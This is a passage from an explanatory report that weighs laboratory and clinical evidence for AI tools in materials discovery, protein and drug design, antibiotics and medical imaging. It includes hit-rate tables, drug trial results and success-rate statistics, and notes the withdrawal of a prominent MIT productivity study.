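| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 made, including known and partly disordered ones |
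| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 new compounds with a predicted structure |

The teams used different methods and definitions of success, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Gautier's team may have done so well because it searched a single chemical family in which chemists already had a good sense of what would be stable. So computed stability seems to be a much better guide when people use chemical knowledge to narrow the search.

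A hit rate of 9 per cent can also be worthwhile if each attempt is quick and inexpensive, as it is with arc melting. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce one or two new materials in five years. Slower methods might have produced some of the compounds that arc melting did not.

### Materials that tools helped to find

One of the strongest cases, a system called CAMEO, started with a desired function instead of a catalogue. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*. Its AI planner chose the next measurement at a powerful X-ray source. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) credits CAMEO with discovering a new material for phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a solid between two states. CAMEO is a narrow tool, and people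 set its aim and the range of materials it could search.

Combining prediction with faster laboratory methods also worked for phosphosulfides, a little-explored class of compounds that are difficult to make. In *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides*, Sanz Rodrigo and Kryger-Nelson (2026) report that each experiment produced a thin film with over 100 compositions. They made four distinct compounds in four experiments, without any earlier recipes. Machine learning helped predict the compounds' electronic properties, but much of the speed came from making so many compositions at once.

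Smaller successes are easy to overstate. Dairaghi describes how a team led by Joseph Montoya used machine learning to screen three-element oxides for about $2.50 per compound identified. The team chose six targets and found one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Di Gianluca and colleagues add that the new compounds in this study were not the predicted ones. The prediction was useful in leading the chemists to a productive combination of elements, but it did not identify the compounds they would find. In 2025, another team used machine learning to find two further oxides.

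These cases show that narrow tools can help researchers make new materials and, with CAMEO, find one suited to a particular use. None of them shows that a material has reached commercial use. For that, a crystal would also have to perform well in a device, last for years and be cheap enough to manufacture.

### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

For about six months, there also seemed to be excellent evidence of what AI could do for a whole laboratory. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about a large US company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39 per cent and product innovation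 by 17 per cent. The best scientists supposedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

Such a study would have been exceptionally valuable because it would have tested the tool itself in a randomised trial and measured patents and products as well as candidate materials. Major newspapers and journals covered the paper, and according to Futurism, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic".

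In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) explains that the university had conducted a confidential review and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Privacy rules kept it from disclosing what the review had found. Acemoglu and a fellow economist, David Autor, thanked in the paper, had raised concerns with MIT and now said that nobody should rely on the findings.

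The paper's numbers therefore cannot count as evidence, and neither can its plausible claim that the best scientists benefit most. The paper's withdrawal does not show that AI tools fail to make materials laboratories more productive. The remaining evidence consists of synthesis tests, which measure how often predictions succeed, and individual discoveries, which show what a tool can contribute at its best. Neither includes a comparison with similar laboratories that worked without the tools, so the size of any productivity gain is unknown.

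## Laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins and drug molecules

Drug designers, like materials chemists, have to test computer-generated candidates in the laboratory. Their first test is less demanding than the materials chemists', because a candidate only has to bind to its target, which a laboratory can usually check within weeks.

### The early steps of drug discovery

Drug discovery usually starts with choosing a target, such as an enzyme that seems to drive a disease. Researchers then look for a hit, a molecule that binds to the target. Chemists change the hit piece by piece until it binds more tightly, lasts longer in the body and does not affect other proteins. Researchers then test the improved molecule for safety in animals and, if it passes, in people.

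AI tools now help with all of these early steps. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists finding a target, designing a molecule and predicting its behaviour. It adds that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", so the label may mean AI helped with only one step. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns the search for a hit.

Researchers express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, $K_D$. This is the concentration of the drug at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached, so a lower value means tighter binding. At a concentration $C$, the occupied share of the target is

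$$\frac{C}{C + K_D}$$

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a drug with a $K_D$ of 1 nM occupies 91 per cent of its target, one with a $K_D$ of 100 nM occupies 9 per cent, and one with a $K_D$ of 10,000 nM occupies only 0.1 per cent. All three could count as hits in a lenient test.

### Designed proteins

Many modern drugs are proteins, especially antibodies. Companies usually find new antibodies by immunising animals or screening huge libraries of candidates. Protein designers instead try to build a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen spot on the target.

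*Protein engineering*, a status report on the field, describes the usual steps for designing a binder. Researchers first pick a few amino acids on the target where the binder should attach. RFdiffusion (a diffusion model, like AlphaFold3) or a similar program then generates a protein backbone that fits there. A second network chooses amino acids that are likely to fold into that backbone. Finally, a program such as AlphaFold2 predicts the structure of each design, and researchers discard those whose predicted shape differs from the intended one.

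Earlier designers relied on physics-based software and had to test huge numbers of designs. For *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, researchers generated about 2 million designs for each of four targets and tested about 20,000 per target, roughly 80,000 in all. Yeast cells displayed the designs on their surface, so a single experiment could sort thousands of them. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that success rates with the older methods were generally below 1 per cent or even 0.01 per cent, depending on the target.

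*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* reported in 2023 that 19 per cent of designs bound their targets, with 95 designs tested for each of five targets. A design counted as binding if, at a concentration of 10,000 nM, it gave at least half the signal of a known binder. That threshold is lenient, but the success rate was about 100 times that of the older method on the same targets. The team credits a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and another factor of ten to filtering the designs with AlphaFold2, a practical benefit of structure prediction that CASP could not measure. All the binding sites were water-repelling, and the team did not know how well the method would work on other types.

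BindCraft designs binders with AlphaFold2 by adjusting a protein sequence until the network predicts that it will bind. Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, report success rates between 10 and 100 per cent, depending on the target. A 2026 Princeton University lecture, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, gives an average of 46 per cent. Outside users had mixed results when they applied BindCraft to peptides, which are shorter chains of amino acids. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for a site on another protein, WDR5, but none for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that several cancer drugs act on.

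Antibodies are harder to design because they bind through flexible loops. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) notes that earlier computational methods rarely exceeded a hit rate of 0.1 per cent. The company tested its own system, Chai-2, on 52 targets for which the Protein Data Bank contained no antibody. Of 701 designs, 109 bound (15.5 per cent), and 26 of the targets got at least one binder. These are the company's own results, but several other laboratories had about as much success with designs from a rival open system, described in *BoltzGen*. Testing 15 or fewer designs per target, they found nanobodies (small, single-chain antibodies) that bound at nanomolar strength to about two thirds of nine unfamiliar targets.

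Two studies from late 2026 show that hit rates still vary widely. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports 29 hits against PD-L1, a rate of 83 per cent. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a campaign against GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An earlier attempt against GM2A with 30 designs had produced no hits. An AI agent guided the new designs, and an outside company tested them.

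| System | Type of design | Targets | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Small proteins | 5 | 19% of 475 |
| Chai-2 | Small proteins | 5 | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Chai-2 | Nanobodies | 18 | 41 of 205 (20%) |
| Chai-2 | Two-part antibody fragments | 43 | 68 of 496 (14%) |
| ProteoCraft | Small proteins | 1 | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| ProteoCraft | Nanobodies | 1 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Agent-guided design | Small proteins | 1 | 6 of 89 (7%) |

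These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the targets and definitions differ. PD-L1 is a popular test case for which RFdiffusion and Chai-2 had already produced binders, whereas nobody had reported a designed binder for GM2A. ProteoCraft's nine nanobodies are only those that cells produced well enough to test. For GM2A, the outside company classed nine designs as binders, but only six had a $K_D$ below 1,000 nM, so the hit rate could be 10 or 7 per cent.

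A design can also appear to bind because it sticks to the test equipment. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind to a target, over three rounds of laboratory tests. For the muscle protein myoglobin, the hit rate fell from 10 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the second, as the team screened out strands that stuck to the supporting material. It rose to 34 per cent (184 of 549) in the third. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, all 167 designs failed in the first round because the ends of the strands stuck to the middle. In the third round, 131 of 311 bound. The agents made much of this progress by learning from laboratory results.

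### How many tests a higher hit rate saves

Suppose each design has the same chance $p$ of binding, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one hit among $n$ designs is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A laboratory needs to test about 3,000 designs for a 95 per cent chance of a hit at the old antibody hit rate of 0.1 per cent, but only 18 at Chai-2's rate of 15.5 per cent. A small laboratory can make and test 18 proteins one by one, and Chai Discovery went from design to results in under two weeks.

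The saving in money is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because a yeast experiment tests thousands of designs together. But BindCraft's developers recall in *Protein binders out of the computer* that such experiments were slow and unreliable, and that hits often failed when the team made the proteins outside the original test.

The chance of success also varies widely between targets. Chai Discovery tested an average of 13 or 14 designs per target. If every design had had a 15.5 per cent chance of binding, about nine in ten targets would have got a binder, but only half did. For a difficult target, a laboratory might test 18 designs, or even 100, and find no binder. The average hit rate is therefore a poor guide to a drug company's chances with a particular protein.

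### Antibiotics

The search for antibiotics is a more direct test because researchers can see whether a molecule kills bacteria, not just whether it binds to a protein. In 2020, a team at MIT trained a neural network on its own measurements of how about 2,300 molecules affected the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing compounds, many of them developed for other diseases. One of them, a failed diabetes drug that the team renamed halicin, killed several kinds of resistant bacteria and cured infections in mice. The team later applied the network to more than 100 million molecules and tested 23 of them, and eight were active against bacteria.

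Those searches could only find molecules already on a list, whereas newer systems can generate new ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* reviews one project by Krishnan and colleagues. They screened over 45 million molecular fragments, used the results to guide the design of complete molecules, and filtered out those likely to harm human cells. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes another project, which generated antimicrobial peptides.

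| Search | Considered by computer | Tested in the laboratory | Active against bacteria | Effective in mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | About 6,000 existing compounds | 99 | 51 | Halicin |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Over 36 million generated molecules | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Antimicrobial peptides | 104 generated peptides | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The drop from 36 million molecules to 24 is the steepest in the table, partly because of chemistry. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* warns that, without extra constraints, generative models propose many molecules that are unstable or impossible to make. The crystal catalogues have a similar problem, but here seven of the 24 tested molecules worked. That rate is encouraging for new antibiotics, but the sample is small, and researchers choose the most promising molecules to test.

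None of these molecules appears to have entered a human trial. The closest case is a patient who received AI-designed phages, which are viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Radical Numerics (2026), a start-up, announced in October 2026 that the phages had been designed with its genome model, Omnii-1. Doctors gave them under compassionate use, which allows untested treatments when no satisfactory alternative exists. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) reported that the patient's *E. coli* had resisted both antibiotics and the available phages. *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the designed phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but that the company had not said whether the patient improved. Even a recovery would be weak evidence that the phages worked, because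 there was no comparison group.

### Predicting how tightly a molecule binds

Chemists improving a hit need to know which of many small changes will make it bind more tightly. The groups in CASP16 predicted this poorly. The traditional alternative is free energy perturbation, a physics-based simulation that gradually turns one molecule into another and calculates the change in binding. It is slow and normally needs an experimental structure of the target.

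In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system it says is more accurate than these simulations and needs no experimental structure. The accuracy figures in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* all come from the company's own tests. On one set of compounds, the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.85 for IsoDDE and 0.78 for the simulations. Squaring these correlations shows that IsoDDE's predictions accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in binding strength, against 61 per cent for the simulations. On a second set, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.73 for IsoDDE and 0.72 for the simulations.

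IsoDDE also scored 0.75 on the CASP16 compounds, where the next best method scored 0.65. This was not a blind test, because the contest's results were already public.

The gains in predicting structures were larger. IsoDDE correctly placed 50 per cent of the drug-like molecules that were least similar to its training data, compared with 23 per cent for AlphaFold3. On 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, it reached high accuracy in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for AlphaFold3. If these results hold up, they are progress on two of the weaknesses that CASP16 exposed.

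Outside scientists cannot easily check Isomorphic's claims, because the company has released neither the system nor a full description of how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, calls the system a major advance but adds that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda points out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, and nobody outside knows how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed an open rival called Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential. If he is right, others should be able to catch up using public data; if not, further progress may depend on expensive experiments, as it seems to for RNA.

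In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion and reported "positive preclinical results", but gave no figures. Its first drugs had not yet entered clinical trials. The company says it now combines its prediction models with AI agents, so narrow tools alone may not explain any later successes.

### From a hit to a medicine

A drug has to reach its target. A molecule that patients swallow must dissolve, cross the gut wall and get past the liver. Designed proteins usually have to be injected, since the gut would digest them, and most cannot enter cells. One of Chai-2's successful designs binds UNG, an enzyme that repairs DNA inside the cell, where an ordinary antibody would not reach it. Chai Discovery chose its targets to test the method, not to treat a disease, so some of the 26 successes could not become drugs without a way into the cell.

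Safety also needs separate tests. A binder may attach to the wrong proteins, clump together or provoke an immune reaction. Chai Discovery checked several designs against other proteins and found that they bound specifically. It had not yet measured how well the designs withstand heat or whether they clump, and it had only estimated the risk of immune reactions by computer. When small molecules cause harm, it is often to the liver or heart.

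The target may also be the wrong one. Suppose patients with a disease have high levels of some protein because the disease damages their cells. A drug could block that protein completely and leave the disease untouched. This risk is lower for antibiotics, since killing the bacteria removes the cause of the infection, and much higher for diseases such as Alzheimer's, whose causes researchers still dispute. Dubach similarly points out in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that early human trials can show that people tolerate a drug before anyone knows whether it treats their disease.

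## Clinical trials of drugs found with AI

Laboratory tests can show that a molecule binds to its target or kills bacteria, but only trials in people can show that it treats a disease. These trials take years, so the drugs with late-stage results today were designed around 2020 or earlier.

### The three phases

Companies normally test a new drug in three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. AIAIAI.FYI summarises the FDA's description of them:

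| Phase | People | Main questions | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? What are the side effects? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative? Is it still safe when many more people take it? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

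Phase 1 mainly tests how well people absorb the molecule, how long it stays in the blood and what dose they tolerate. The volunteers are often healthy, so the results are usually little evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the drug's target changes the disease. Companies often split it into a small phase 2a and a larger phase 2b. Phase 3 usually consists of large randomised trials against a placebo or an existing drug. According to FDA figures, about 6 in 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

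### What "AI-discovered" means

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs, includes drugs for which AI chose the target, designed the molecule or found a new use for an old compound. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the count also includes vaccines and any compound that acts on a target AI identified, even if chemists designed the compound conventionally.

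Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a set of drug programmes in which the IQVIA Institute, part of a health data company, had verified the use of AI. Most used AI in the least ambitious way, to help design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to help find the target, and only a handful used it for both.

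If AI chose a drug's target and the drug works in a trial, AI has helped researchers understand the disease. If AI only designed a molecule for a known target, a successful trial shows that it can help with chemistry.

A loosely applied label can also credit AI with results that came from other methods. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, review four cancer proteins that chemists had long considered impossible to block or repair with drugs. They conclude that experiments and conventional computation were decisive for all four. Generative AI has not yet contributed to any approved or clinically successful drug against these proteins.

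The main cases differ widely in both AI's contribution and how far they got:

| Drug | Disease | AI's main contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | New use for an approved drug | Approved for this use in 2022 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Help in designing the molecule | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | In phase 3 |
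| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improving an antibody | In phase 3 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | New use for a known compound | Dropped after phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Target | Failed in phase 2a |
| EXS-21546 | Cancer | Molecule | Dropped in early trials |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Dropped after phase 1 |
| VRG50635 | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Target | Dropped after an early trial |

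AIAIAI.FYI, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no drug discovered or designed by AI that has full FDA approval. Baricitinib is an exception only if finding a new use for an existing drug counts as discovery.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the most advanced drug for which AI helped find both the target and the molecule. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

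Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that developed the drug, describes how one program ranked possible targets by combining data on gene and protein activity in scarred tissue with information from scientific papers and patents. In one of its rankings, the top candidate was TNIK, an enzyme that few researchers had considered as a target for this disease. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work took roughly 18 months, from finding the target to choosing a molecule to develop further. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

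The phase 2a trial, which primarily aimed to test safety, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, while the patients continued their usual medicines. Side effects were about equally common in all four groups, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

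A secondary result drew attention: forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on the placebo. The 119 mL difference is large for this disease, since patients on a placebo in earlier trials typically lost around 200 mL in a year.

The estimated benefit is also very uncertain, because each group had only about 18 patients. Insilico Medicine reports that two patients, one of them in the placebo group, each had two lung capacity measurements before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL, so it also analysed the results without them. In a group of 18, an error of 600 mL in one patient shifts the average by 33 mL. Choosing the best of three dosing schedules also tends to exaggerate the benefit, although the company found that lung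 capacity improved more at higher doses. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped phase 2b and moved to phase 3 in China. The phase 3 trial is due to compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The trial should therefore take about three years, roughly twice as long as the discovery work.

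Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as hoping that rentosertib will "outperform the standard of care". A placebo-controlled trial cannot show directly whether it beats the existing drugs. Lung capacity is also a surrogate outcome, though regulators accepted it for the two main existing drugs. A trial of 320 patients is probably too small to show whether rentosertib helps people live longer.

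### Zasocitinib

The evidence that zasocitinib works is far stronger, but it is less clear how much AI contributed to its discovery. Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes red, scaly patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps cause the inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda now owns it.

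Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 adults. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* gives the results after 16 weeks. In the smaller trial, 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32 per cent on apremilast and 11 per cent on the placebo. In the larger trial, the figures were 69, 30 and 13 per cent.

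A third trial was a harder test for zasocitinib because it compared the drug with deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu), which also blocks TYK2. In it, 606 patients in eight countries took one drug or the other, and neither they nor their doctors knew which (Takeda, 2026). After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*).

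Skin clearance is close to what patients care about, unlike many surrogate endpoints. *Zasocitinib Phase 3 Data Demonstrate Rapid, Durable Skin Clearance in Plaque Psoriasis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) reports that up to 60 per cent of patients in the placebo-controlled trials said by week 24 that psoriasis no longer affected their daily lives. A 16-week comparison cannot rule out rare or delayed harms, which matter for a drug that people may take for years.

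The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, does not call it the first AI-discovered drug, though many headlines probably will if the agency approves it. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

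Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds in its search for zasocitinib, using a mixture of physics-based simulation and machine learning, AIAIAI.FYI reports. *Discovery of a Potent and Selective Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibitor* (Leit et al., 2023) credits free energy perturbation, the physics-based method for predicting binding, with an important part in finding the core of the molecule. Nobody seems to have measured how much each method contributed, but physics-based simulation appears to have contributed a large share. The drug's target, tyrosine kinase 2, was also already known. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence for designing drugs by computer, but much weaker evidence for machine learning in particular.

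### Baricitinib

Randomised trials have linked only one of the AI-assisted proposals in the table to fewer deaths, and it was for a new use of an existing drug. In early February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI and Imperial College London proposed in *The Lancet* treating COVID-19 with baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis pill sold by the US company Eli Lilly.

BenevolentAI had a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases that machine learning had partly extracted from scientific papers. The researchers searched it for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering cells. They focused on AAK1, a human enzyme that helps cells take in material from outside. The graph contained 378 compounds that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked it strongly. The researchers preferred baricitinib because an ordinary dose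 should block AAK1 and the drug also calms inflammation.

Three large randomised trials then tested it in hospital patients:

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days, with baricitinib | Died within 28 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (US National Institutes of Health) | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER (Eli Lilly) | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| RECOVERY (University of Oxford) | 8,156 | 12.4% | 13.6% |

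In ACTT-2, patients who received baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered about a day sooner than those on remdesivir alone, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in deaths. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of keeping patients from getting worse, but found a clear reduction in deaths. RECOVERY gives the most reliable estimate because of its size. Baricitinib prevented about one death for every 80 patients treated in that trial, most of whom were already taking a steroid. When the RECOVERY team combined all the trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, with nearly 12,000 patients, the risk of death was about 20 per cent lower with treatment. The FDA approved baricitinib for adults in hospital with COVID-19 in May 2022.

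These trials are excellent evidence for baricitinib, but they did not test the knowledge graph. Steroids and another anti-inflammatory drug, tocilizumab, also reduced deaths from COVID-19, so baricitinib probably helped mainly by calming inflammation, not by keeping the virus out of cells. Doctors might well have tried it for that reason without AI. The proposal may still have saved lives by getting the trials started sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner. Baricitinib could reach patients quickly because doctors already knew its dose and main risks, and because COVID-19 trials could recruit patients fast and count deaths within a month.

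### Candidates that failed

REC-994, from the US company Recursion, was also an old compound with a proposed new use. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of weak blood vessels in the brain can bleed, and for which no drug was approved. Recursion's founders had used software to compare microscope images of cells and pick out known compounds that made diseased cells look healthier.

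After the tool found that REC-994 changed how cells looked, Recursion gave the drug or a placebo to 62 patients for a year. The drug appeared safe, and brain scans suggested that the malformations had shrunk in patients on the higher dose. But neither patients nor doctors reported a clear improvement, and longer follow-up did not confirm the trend in the scans. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists the drug's limited efficacy among the reasons the company cut back its pipeline.

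BenevolentAI also had a drug fail, an eczema ointment called BEN-2293. The company's software had identified a family of proteins, the Trk receptors, as a possible cause of both itching and inflammation. In a phase 2a trial with 91 patients, the ointment was safe but reduced neither itching nor inflammation significantly more than a placebo. The company announced the results in April 2023 and then cut its staff. A similar approach at the same company had therefore produced one proposal that worked in patients and one that did not, and the computer analysis alone could not show which would work.

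Exscientia, a British company that later merged with Recursion, dropped two prominent candidates for different reasons. One, EXS-21546, was a cancer drug that blocked the A2A receptor, a protein that can weaken the immune response to tumours. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the company stopped developing it after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs had limited effect. The doubt was about the target, so even a perfectly designed molecule would have had the same problem.

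The other candidate, DSP-1181, attracted wide attention in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter a human trial. Exscientia designed it with a Japanese drug company, which dropped it after phase 1 even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies often drop drugs for reasons such as competition and business strategy, so the decision doesn't show that the molecule was badly designed.

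Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Its drug candidate, VRG50635, did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Such failures don't show that AI performs worse than conventional methods, because about two in three drugs fail in phase 2, according to the FDA. Showing whether AI improves the odds requires counting the successes and failures of many drugs.

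### Success rates

Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. They put the phase 1 success rate at 80 to 90 per cent, based on 21 successes among 24 drugs. Only 10 drugs had phase 2 results, and four of them had succeeded.

Ten drugs are too few for a precise estimate. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ among $n$ drugs, the 95 per cent interval is

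$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.4$ and $n = 10$, this becomes

$$\frac{0.592 \pm 0.359}{1.384}$$

or about 17 to 69 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with AI halving the usual success rate of about a third, and also with AI doubling it. If 40 of 100 drugs had succeeded, the interval would have been much narrower, at 31 to 50 per cent.

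For phase 1, where there were 21 successes in 24, the same formula gives a range of 69 to 96 per cent. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical success rate of 40 to 65 per cent, and AI's advantage over that would be hard to explain by luck. The advantage is less clear against the FDA's figure of about 70 per cent. If that were the true rate for AI drugs too, 21 or more successes in 24 would happen by chance about four times in 100.

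The drugs in the count may also differ from other drugs in ways unrelated to AI. Researchers cited in the same review argue that AI companies mostly work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Suppose that 85 per cent of drugs for familiar targets pass phase 1, but only 60 per cent of those for new targets. If four in five AI drugs and two in five conventional drugs have familiar targets, 80 per cent of the AI drugs and 70 per cent of the conventional ones will pass. AI would then seem to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, even if it had not improved the drugs themselves.

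Companies' own descriptions of their drugs can also distort the count, because companies have more reason to advertise AI's part in a success than in a failure. Searching only companies founded around AI leaves out drugs that large, older companies found with similar software. Most of the 75 drugs were still in trials, so the success rate could change considerably as their results come in.

IQVIA's 2026 comparison avoids some of these problems. It includes only drugs that the institute had verified were developed using AI, and compares them with other drugs from companies of similar type and size. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI drugs succeeded in phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over the comparison group. In phase 2 the AI drugs did about as well as the comparison group, and too few had finished phase 3 for a useful comparison.

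Because the phase 2 success rates were equal, the higher phase 1 rate means that a larger share of the AI drugs that start human trials reach phase 3. The equal rates also suggest that AI did not just help weak drugs pass phase 1, since more of those drugs should then have failed in phase 2. But the group was small, and matching companies by size does not ensure that their drugs had equally familiar targets.

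Both counts fit the idea that AI helps more with molecules than with choosing targets. Chemists have measured how thousands of compounds dissolve, break down and poison cells, so a predictor can learn from many examples. Researchers have tested far fewer targets thoroughly in patients, and each new one takes years and a great deal of money. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither count separates the effect of AI from the choice of target.

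Across the industry, IQVIA found no change in success rates from the year before. Drug development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, partly because trials were slow to recruit patients and companies waited longer between trials.

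## Trials and regulatory records of AI medical imaging

Drug companies must normally show in clinical trials that a drug works before selling it in the United States, but most makers of medical imaging software don't have to do this for their products. Imaging still has some of the most direct evidence on any narrow AI tool, because its trials can test the tool itself and not just a product made with its help.

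### How imaging tools work

Most imaging tools are neural networks that learn from scans with known diagnoses. To train one for breast cancer, developers collect mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and record whether each woman turned out to have cancer. A common design, the convolutional neural network, moves small pattern detectors across the image. Early detectors respond to edges and bright spots, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a cluster of spots or a mass with a ragged outline. The trained tool scores how suspicious each new scan looks and may outline the suspicious areas.

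Someone must choose the score above which a scan counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose 8 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. A test with a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent finds six of the cancers and wrongly flags about 15 women without cancer. If the specificity fell to 97 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 30.

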